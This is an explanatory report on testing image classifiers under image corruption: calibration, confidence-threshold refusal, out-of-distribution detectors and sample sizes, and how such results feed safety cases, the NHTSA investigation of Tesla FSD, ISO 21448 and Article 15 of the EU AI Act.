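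Results on satellite images also suggest that relying on one kind of corruption is risky. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares 16 pretrained networks and reports that ECE rises steeply with severity. Swin-Tiny was the best calibrated under simulated cloud at severity 2 and above, but only average under motion blur. Its ECE under motion blur at severity 3 was 0.09, compared with 0.04 for a large vision transformer.

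Roschewitz and colleagues studied real shifts, such as new scanners, hospitals and staining methods, on eight tasks with 420 trained models. Classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, both before and after the shift. Enlarging the calibration set by about a tenth with unrelated pictures of textures also helped under shift, but it often worsened calibration on ordinary pictures. Ensembles remained one of the most effective remedies, though adding the texture pictures often made them worse. Many of these shifts change the patients or the mix of diagnoses as well as the image, so the results are only indirect evidence about camera damage.

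A classifier can also indicate uncertainty by giving several possible labels. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tests sets of labels that should include the right one 90% of the time. Averaged over Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and motion blur, the share of sets that included the right label fell from 90.5% at severity 1 to 86.6% at severity 5 for CLIP, and from 88.5% to 70.0% for SigLIP. Under the strongest noise, the sets contained 146 to 271 labels on average, which is too many to be much use as an answer, though the size of the sets does signal a problem with the image.

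### Refusal

The simplest way to use confidence is to set a threshold and let the system decline to answer below it. Two numbers describe the result. Coverage is the share of pictures that the system answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those. (In work on sets of labels, "coverage" instead means the share of sets that contain the right label.)

Suppose a system receives 1,000 degraded pictures, classifies 600 and refuses the rest. If it gets 570 right, its coverage is 60% and its error on the pictures it classified is 30/600, or 5%. If it would also have been right on 190 of the 400 it refused, its accuracy without refusal would be 76%. A second system with 80% accuracy on all 1,000 pictures might get only 540 of its 600 most confident answers right, an error of 10%. The second system is better if every picture needs an answer, but the first is better if someone can deal with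 the refused pictures.

Almost any system can lower its error rate by answering only the easiest pictures, so testers plot the error rate against coverage, the share of pictures answered, for every confidence threshold. They also need to allow for chance. With 30 mistakes in 600 independent answers, the true error rate could be as high as about 6.7%, at 95% confidence. To conclude that it is below 5%, they could allow at most about 20 mistakes in those 600 answers.

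*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) shows how to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee on the error rate. The study used a ResNet-18 with 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It fixed 315 candidate rules before looking at the calibration labels, then calculated an upper limit on the error for each. Trying many rules makes it more likely that one will look good by luck, so the study divided the permitted 5% chance of a wrong guarantee by 315. With 1,000 calibration pictures and a target of at most 5% error, the best rule answered 84.8% of the test pictures and was wrong on 2.1% of those.

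The guarantee holds only if future pictures come from the same source as the calibration pictures. Gogulapati tested one network on clean pictures and makes no claim about corrupted ones.

### Why a threshold may not carry over

A confidence threshold set on clean images can fail in two ways on degraded ones. If confidence falls faster than accuracy, the system refuses many images it would have labelled correctly. If confidence falls too slowly, the system labels too many images and the error rate rises.

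Suppose a threshold lets a system answer 90% of clean pictures with 2% error, and 70% of dark ones with 15% error. If a tenth of all pictures are dark, they make up 8% of the answered pictures but 39% of the mistakes. The overall error on answered pictures is only 3%, so someone who monitors only that figure would probably miss the problem.

Setting the threshold on synthetic corruptions helps only if confidence and correctness are related in the same way on real ones. The satellite results show that this relation can change even between simulated corruptions. A threshold tuned on sharp, independent noise may be too lenient for the smeared grain in photos taken in the dark.

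Confidence can also mislead on real captures. In about 27% of cases on Yuan and colleagues' small prints, the classifier labeled at least one of the 27 shots correctly but was more confident in a wrong label for another shot, so Lens picked that one. On the large prints, this happened in about 10% of cases. Some of the correct labels may have been lucky, so these figures probably overstate the problem somewhat.

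### New objects and badly photographed ones

A classifier can also be highly confident about an object that fits none of its labels. If the only labels are mug, dog and bus, it must choose one of them even for a violin. Out-of-distribution detectors are meant to catch such inputs by scoring how familiar each picture looks, so that the system can reject those that are too unfamiliar.

A picture can be unfamiliar because it shows a new kind of object (semantic shift) or because it shows a familiar object in a new way (covariate shift). Rejecting the violin is always right because it has no correct label on the list, but a dark photograph of a mug does have one. *COOkeD* (2025) states the usual convention that detectors should accept such a photograph because the classifier ought to be able to label it. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses "full-spectrum"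 tests, which follow this convention by adding degraded pictures of familiar objects to the clean ones that the detector has to accept.

If the mug is so dark that the classifier calls it a bus, following the convention means accepting a wrong answer. Averly and Chao instead propose that the detector should accept pictures of familiar objects that the classifier labels correctly and reject all others. This definition is closer to what a user needs, but the right decision for the same photograph may then differ between classifiers.

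### Detectors on real captures

Baek and colleagues tested both definitions on ImageNet-ES, their collection of photographed screen images, using EfficientNet-B0 as the classifier and five detectors. MSP, the oldest detector, is the highest softmax probability. ODIN adds temperature scaling and a tiny change to the input. ReAct and ASH alter the network's internal responses before calculating a score, and ViM also checks whether those responses fit the pattern found on training pictures.

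Baek and colleagues plotted score distributions for three detectors, ViM, MSP and ODIN. Under the usual definition, all three clearly separated the original files from pictures of textures, which belong to none of the classes. But the scores of the real captures spread over the whole range between the two, so treating all these captures as familiar, or all as unfamiliar, would produce many errors.

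Under the alternative definition, a good detector should give higher familiarity scores at camera settings where the classifier is more accurate. Baek and colleagues compared average score and accuracy at 54 combinations of light and manual camera settings. Scores from MSP and ODIN tracked accuracy fairly well, while those from ReAct, ASH and ViM tracked it less closely. ViM's scores rose sharply as accuracy approached zero, so it accepted many pictures that the classifier got wrong. Yet ViM was the best of the five detectors on five collections of new kinds of object.

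Baek and colleagues suggest that years of work on recognizing new objects may have made detectors worse at handling degraded ones. Their result is a good reason not to choose a detector by its score on new objects alone. But ImageNet-ES mainly tests bad exposure, so the result doesn't show that ViM fails on every kind of bad picture. Scores also do better in the comparison if they predict the classifier's mistakes, which is a natural use of confidence but not ViM's main purpose. Gogulapati found a similar difference on clean pictures. Confidence ranked a random mistake as more doubtful than a random correct answer 92% of the time, compared with 82% for a simple measure of distance from typical internal responses.

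### Detecting new objects when every picture is degraded

Corruptions such as fog affect images of new objects as well as familiar ones, so *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same corruption to both, using the 15 ImageNet-C types at severity 5. The next table gives the chance that a detector rates a random familiar object as more familiar than a random new one, averaged over five collections of new objects. Guessing would give 50%.

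| Detector | Clean pictures (%) | Corrupted pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9 | 72.8 |
| ODIN | 81.9 | 80.0 |
| ASH | 85.8 | 76.4 |
| ReAct | 70.7 | 64.0 |
| ViM | 87.6 | 30.3 |
| DART | 96.1 | 89.1 |

ViM was the best of the five older detectors on clean pictures and by far the worst on corrupted ones, where it usually rated a new object as more familiar than a known one. Lee and colleagues suggest that corruption makes reference data from clean training pictures misleading. The size of the drop depends on the network and the task. With a smaller network trained on CIFAR-100, ViM scored 62.9% on corrupted pictures, slightly above MSP's 61.6%.

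DART, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, uses no training pictures as a reference. It sorts the first batch of incoming pictures by confidence into probably familiar and probably new, and averages the network's internal responses for each group. If a later picture is at distance $d_F$ from the familiar average and $d_N$ from the new one, its familiarity score is

$$1-\frac{d_F}{d_F+d_N}.$$

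Distances of 2 and 6, for example, give a score of 0.75. DART updates both averages with every batch, so they follow the corruption as it changes. It also combines scores from several layers of the network, because noise and blur disturb different layers.

DART depends on a steady supply of new objects. In the main tests they made up half of every batch, far more than most cameras would see. Lee and colleagues report that very uneven batches can destabilize the averages, although a special starting procedure kept the method reliable when only 1% of the pictures showed new objects. Performance fell to 68.1% when they mixed all five collections of new objects. All the corruptions were synthetic, and the experiment didn't measure whether DART rejects familiar objects that the classifier mislabels.

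### Pictures and sample sizes for a refusal test

A test of the whole refusal rule, including any detector, needs four groups of pictures. The degraded pictures should include real photos from the intended camera.

| Pictures | What the system should do | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects, clear | Answer nearly all | Coverage and error on answered pictures |
| Familiar objects, degraded | Answer those it gets right, refuse the rest | The same for each condition, plus ECE and its direction |
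| New objects, clear | Refuse | Share wrongly answered |
| New objects, degraded | Refuse | Share wrongly answered in each condition |

The team should set the threshold before this test, using other pictures. If the system refuses every foggy picture, the team should report its error in fog as undefined, not zero.

The number of test pictures required depends on the share the system answers. To conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate in fog is below 5%, a team needs at least 59 independent answered pictures with no mistakes, or 93 with one mistake. If the system answers 60% of foggy pictures, the team needs to collect about 100 or 155 of them, respectively.

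## What a held-out corruption result supports in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in stated operating conditions. Those conditions are the places, light, weather, cameras and states of wear in which the system is meant to work. The argument divides a claim about the whole system into smaller claims, until each is specific enough to support with a test, an inspection or a calculation.

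Suppose a driverless tractor pulls trailers around a freight yard, using a camera and a classifier that labels the path ahead "clear" or "blocked". The main claim in its safety case might be that the tractor is acceptably safe in this yard, in daylight, at up to 10 kilometres an hour. This depends on several smaller claims: that the classifier detects people often enough in all the weather the yard gets, that the brakes work, that the tractor stops if the camera fails, and that staff keep the lens clean. A test on held-out corruptions provides evidence for only part of the first of these smaller claims.

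### What the result can support

One clear failure on a held-out corruption is enough to refute the claim that a classifier copes with every kind of bad picture. The noise-trained network, for example, fell to 19.4% accuracy on the strongest contrast corruption even though its average score had improved. If the corruption is synthetic, the team knows what kind of picture to look for but still has to find out whether its camera ever produces it.

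The test can also show which of two classifiers does better on stated corruptions at stated strengths. If the developers kept those corruptions out of training and model selection, the test can show that an improvement extends beyond the corruptions they trained on. For example, DeepAugment with AugMix reduced errors on ImageNet-C and, by a smaller amount, on ImageNet-C-bar, whose corruptions were chosen to be dissimilar to those in ImageNet-C.

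All of this concerns the tested images and others much like them. A safety case usually requires further inferences, and each one needs its own evidence.

### From average error to risk in use

The average error in the yard depends on how often each condition occurs. If $w_i$ is the share of time spent in condition $i$ and $e_i$ the classifier's error rate there, the average is

$$E=\sum_i w_i e_i.$$

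The table gives an invented example.

| Condition | Share of time (%) | Error (%) | Contribution to average error (points) | Share of all mistakes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 97.0 | 2 | 1.94 | 74 |
| Rain | 2.9 | 20 | 0.58 | 22 |
| Sun glare | 0.1 | 90 | 0.09 | 3 |
| All conditions | 100 | | 2.61 | |

The average error is 2.6%, yet the classifier is nearly always wrong in glare. A team that looked only at the average would have little reason to fix this. Eliminating every mistake in glare would lower the average by 0.09 points, the same as reducing the clear-weather error from 2% to 1.9%.

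Glare during a tenth of a percent of working time is also less rare than it sounds. A tractor that works ten hours a day would drive in glare for 36 seconds a day, and a fleet of 50 such tractors would do so for half an hour a day in total.

Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. In clear weather, the classifier may mislabel a single picture and get the next one right. In glare, it may be wrong for several seconds, which is long enough for a collision. Suppose a mistake leads to a collision once in 100,000 times in clear weather, once in 50,000 in rain and once in 1,000 in glare. Glare then accounts for 3% of the mistakes but 74% of the collisions.

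Weighting the conditions equally, as ImageNet-C does, would give an average error of 37%, far above the yard's real rate. The safety case should therefore list the error and frequency for each condition, and set a separate limit on the error in the worst one.

### From no failures to rare failures

A test without any failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

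$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a classifier has no failures in 3,000 independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.1%. A single failure would raise that limit to about 0.16%. To show with the same confidence that failures occur less than once in a million trials, a team would need about 3 million independent trials without a failure.

The limit applies only to pictures with the same mix of conditions as the sample. A classifier might fail on 90% of pictures with glare and on no others. If 0.1% of pictures have glare, its overall failure rate is 0.09%. It has about a 7% chance of getting through 3,000 random pictures without a failure, because only about three of them would have glare. The team would then correctly report a failure rate below 0.1% without knowing that the classifier usually fails in glare.

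To establish the same 0.1% limit on the failure rate in glare, the team would need 3,000 independent pictures taken in glare. Finding them by random sampling would require about 3 million pictures, so the team has to collect them deliberately when the sun is low.

Independence is hard to achieve with video. At 30 pictures a second, 3,000 pictures cover 100 seconds, probably with the same people in the same light. The limit also assumes a single test, so it no longer applies if a team corrects the classifier after each failure and repeats the test on the same pictures until there are no failures.

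### From tested corruptions to future ones

ImageNet-C has 15 corruption types, so it provides only 15 examples for a claim about new corruptions. Suppose a classifier meets an agreed standard on all 15. Even if these types were a random sample of all those the camera will encounter, the formula with $n=15$ would show only that the classifier fails on at most 18% of corruption types.

The corruption types in a held-out test are not a random sample of future corruptions, and some, such as the three kinds of noise, are too similar to count as separate examples. No one could draw a random sample, because there is no complete list of future corruptions. Testing on more types covers more known problems, but it can't produce a probability for unknown ones.

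A safety case can deal with this more honestly by arguing from the causes of degradation. The team lists the ways an image could degrade between the scene and the saved file, as for the loading-dock camera, and names the test, if any, that covers each one. Reviewers can then see which problems no test covers. For these, and for problems missing from the list, the team needs other protection, such as a low speed limit, a second type of sensor, and a rule for investigating every unexpected stop or near miss.

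### From the classifier to the system

The classifier can label an empty path "blocked", which stops the tractor for no reason, or label a path with a person in it "clear", in which case the tractor may hit them. Ordinary accuracy counts both mistakes equally, so a safety case needs a separate error rate for each.

Using several pictures can make a system much safer than a test on single pictures suggests, or hardly safer at all, depending on how independent the classifier's mistakes are. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of people in single pictures, and the tractor brakes if any of five successive pictures is labelled "blocked". The tractor would miss only one person in 100,000 if the mistakes were independent, but one in ten if every miss lasted through all five pictures, as when a drop of water hides the person. Only a test on real sequences can show where the tractor's miss rate falls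 between these two figures. The braking rule also increases needless stops, to about 5% of five-picture sequences if the classifier wrongly reports an obstacle in 1% of single pictures and these errors are independent.

Other sensors help most when they fail under different conditions from the camera. Low sun can blind a camera but doesn't affect radar. The same sun would blind a second camera next to the first, so two cameras with a 90% error rate in glare may be little better than one.

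The last resort is often a person who takes over, which works only if the system detects the problem early enough. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 75 metres in the two and a half seconds that a driver might need to look up, understand the situation and brake. A test of refusal on single images can show how often the system detects that it can't classify an image reliably, but not whether it would warn the driver in time.

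### The investigation of Tesla's driver assistance

A US investigation of Tesla shows that much of the evidence for a safety case lies outside the classifier. In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of Full Self-Driving (FSD) after four crashes in poor visibility. FSD is a driver-assistance system that perceives the road only through cameras and requires the driver to supervise it. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) covers about 2.4 million vehicles and describes the problem broadly, as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

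On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation that now covers about 3.2 million vehicles. The opening document for this stage, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), narrows the problem to the part of FSD that should detect when visibility has deteriorated and warn the driver.

NHTSA had by then identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the 2026 document that closes the preliminary evaluation, NHTSA reports that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The conditions of concern include glare and airborne obscurants such as dust. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

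Tesla reported the fatal crash seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the detection system the next day, 28 June 2024. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting of crashes.

The investigation has not established a defect. NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information on 2 July 2026. In August it gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of them, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The latest report, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, described the investigation as still under way in October.

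The case concerns a whole driving system, including the cameras, object-detection software, warnings and driver. The published documents don't show that a misclassified image caused any of the crashes. A corruption test might have shown that the software performs poorly in glare, but it could not have measured how late a warning came or whether the driver was paying attention.

The letter with the 24 requests, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), is a good guide to the evidence that a claim about such a system needs. Among other things, NHTSA asks for:

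- the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare;
- the time from the first appearance of an obstruction to its detection, the alert and the handover to the driver;
- the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training, validation and test data for the visibility detectors;
- the number of correct and false detections, and of cases that the detectors missed;
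- the reasons for a 2024 update that changed a warning from red to yellow and removed its chime.

In a safety case, the distance at which a classifier first recognizes an obstacle is a more useful measure than its accuracy on a fixed set of pictures. A classifier that recognizes a stopped truck in fog only from 20 metres away would pass a test on close-up pictures, but a fast car could not stop within that distance.

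The counts of false detections matter because poor visibility is rare. Suppose glare is present 0.1% of the time, and a detector catches 95% of it but raises a false alarm during 1% of the time without glare. Glare would then be present for only about 9% of the time the alarm is on, and drivers might learn to ignore the warning. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss more glare. NHTSA asks Tesla whether it observed such trade-offs when it made changes to reduce false detections and the braking they caused.

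Calculating a crash rate in glare would also require the miles driven in glare, but NHTSA asks for the miles that Tesla's vehicles drove each month in each driving mode. Without the mileage in glare, nobody can tell from the nine crashes how much more dangerous glare is than clear weather.

In the letter, NHTSA also lists public statements and asks Tesla whether they match the system's abilities. In one, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, writes that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". If "operate" means driving safely, no list of tested conditions could support a claim that broad. Tesla also said in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates degradation from glare, and NHTSA has asked for the tests behind this claim. If the term means using raw sensor readings, the method could avoid losses in the image signal processor, but it could not recover detail where the sun had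 already saturated the sensor.

### From accidental corruption to attack

Good results under accidental corruption are weak evidence of resistance to an attacker. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 99% of pictures with random noise. An attacker who can try thousands of noise patterns only needs to find one that causes an error.

Protection against attacks doesn't guarantee good results under ordinary damage either, as the adversarially trained network's high error on real blurry photographs showed.

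An attacker can also exploit an ordinary corruption by choosing when it occurs. The classifier in the yard fails 90% of the time in glare, but this hardly affects its average error because glare has a natural frequency of only 0.1%. Someone who shines a strong lamp into the camera can cause a similar failure at any moment, so that frequency no longer limits the risk. The safety case has to include or exclude deliberate interference explicitly, and including it requires tests in which people try to make the system fail.

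### ISO 21448

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise even though nothing is broken. A typical case is a camera that works as designed but performs poorly in low sun. Hazards from faulty components fall under ISO 26262, and attacks fall under a separate cybersecurity standard. A corruption benchmark can include both a dead sensor row and sun glare, but they belong in different parts of a car maker's safety argument.

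The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, assess the risk, improve the system or restrict its use, and test it again. For known hazardous scenarios, they need evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios and keep watching for them after the cars are on the road.

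Held-out corruptions can help with both tasks. A test on real glare provides evidence about a known condition, while strange synthetic corruptions may reveal a weakness that suggests a new condition to investigate. But ISO 21448 sets no passing score for ImageNet-C or similar benchmarks. The developer has to explain why the tests fit the intended roads, weather and sensors, and why the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard is voluntary, although laws and contracts can refer to it.

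### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include certain safety components and medical products. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. In the instructions for use, providers must state the system's level of accuracy and how they measured it.

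The article treats accidents and attacks separately, and a safety case should too. Its fourth paragraph requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible solutions. The fifth paragraph covers attacks, including adversarial examples. Machine-learning researchers often use "robustness" for both resilience to faults and resistance to attacks, so providers who cite a robustness score need to make clear which paragraph they are citing it for.

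The introduction to the act also mentions unexpected situations and systems that can safely interrupt their operation (*Recital 75*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Building a tractor that stops in glare could therefore be a reasonable response to the robustness requirement, even if its classifier never learns to handle glare.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum accuracy under corruption and names no benchmark. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect the legal terms with machine-learning research. For now, a good ImageNet-C score can support a claim of compliance but can't prove it.

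The requirements are also not yet in application. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, set new dates for the rules on high-risk systems:

| Type of system | How the requirements apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification | Directly, from 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the laws in Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | Directly, from 2 August 2028, with possible exceptions where the product law gives at least equal protection |
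| Machinery, which the 2026 regulation moved to Section B | Through new requirements under the machinery law, which must apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Cars and other products in Section B | Through the laws for those products |

Systems already on the market before these dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

Article 15 therefore doesn't apply directly to cars. Instead, the act requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain vehicle-approval rules, as the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 109 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* shows. The yard tractor would probably count as machinery. A classifier that screens retinal photographs for disease would probably fall under medical device rules, so Article 15 could apply to it directly.

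### Does a robustness score measure safety?

Even a fair comparison on relevant corruptions may mainly show which classifier is better in general. Ren and colleagues raise this problem for safety benchmarks of all kinds in *Safetywashing* (2024). They compared dozens of chat models' safety benchmark scores with the models' general capabilities and the computing power used to train them. Many of the safety scores correlated highly with capabilities. A developer could therefore present gains in general capabilities as progress in safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

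These results come from chat models, not image classifiers, so they don't settle what ImageNet-C measures. But the scores of the eight networks compared earlier, from AlexNet to DINOv3, show the same problem. The correlation between clean error and mCE is 0.95 across all eight networks and 0.70 across the six recent ones. Without Franca, the least accurate of the six on clean pictures, the correlation across the remaining five falls to 0.09.

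Five models are far too few for a reliable correlation, but the pattern makes sense. Large differences in general accuracy dominate networks' corruption scores, but among networks that are about equally accurate on clean pictures, a corruption test can reveal differences that the clean score doesn't.

One reply to Ren and colleagues is that the cause of an improvement doesn't matter to the person in front of the tractor. This is right for a safety case, because it depends on the classifier's error rate in use.

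The criticism is stronger against a researcher who says that a new training method improves safety, because that researcher has to show a gain in effective robustness.

Choosing benchmarks for their low correlation with capabilities would not solve the problem either. Ren and colleagues themselves caution that a low correlation doesn't necessarily reflect a benchmark's quality. For example, scores on a photo-mosaic test could be almost unrelated to general accuracy, and the test could still be useless for assessing a classifier used in a freight yard.

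### Rewriting a claim that is too broad

Suppose the team in the yard has improved its classifier and wants to write: "The classifier is robust to unseen corruptions, so the tractor is safe in all weather." The first half doesn't name the corruptions, and the second half makes a claim about the tractor that no test of the classifier could support. A defensible version might read:

> We photographed 300 independent scenes with a person in the tractor's path, in rain, with the camera model used in the yard. Version 4 of the classifier missed 6 of the people, and version 3 missed 60. With 95% confidence, version 4 misses at most about 4% of people in single pictures taken in such conditions. We did not add rain to the training pictures or use it to choose between versions, but we have not searched the pretraining pictures for it. In sun glare, version 4 missed 54 of 60 people, so the tractor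 must not drive in glare. We did not test fog, snow, darkness, other camera models or deliberate interference.

This version gives the number of people missed, which matters more here than overall accuracy. It describes rain as excluded from the team's own training rather than unseen, because the pretraining pictures may contain it. It also reports the bad result in glare and restricts use accordingly.

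The claim about the tractor still needs separate evidence. A miss rate of up to 4% in single pictures may be acceptable if later pictures or a radar sensor catch most of the people the classifier misses, which the team can test by driving the tractor towards dummies in the rain. The team also has to show that the tractor detects glare and stops before it reaches anyone. If the camera's manufacturer later changes the image processing, the team will have to repeat at least some of these tests, because the results apply to pictures made with the old processing.
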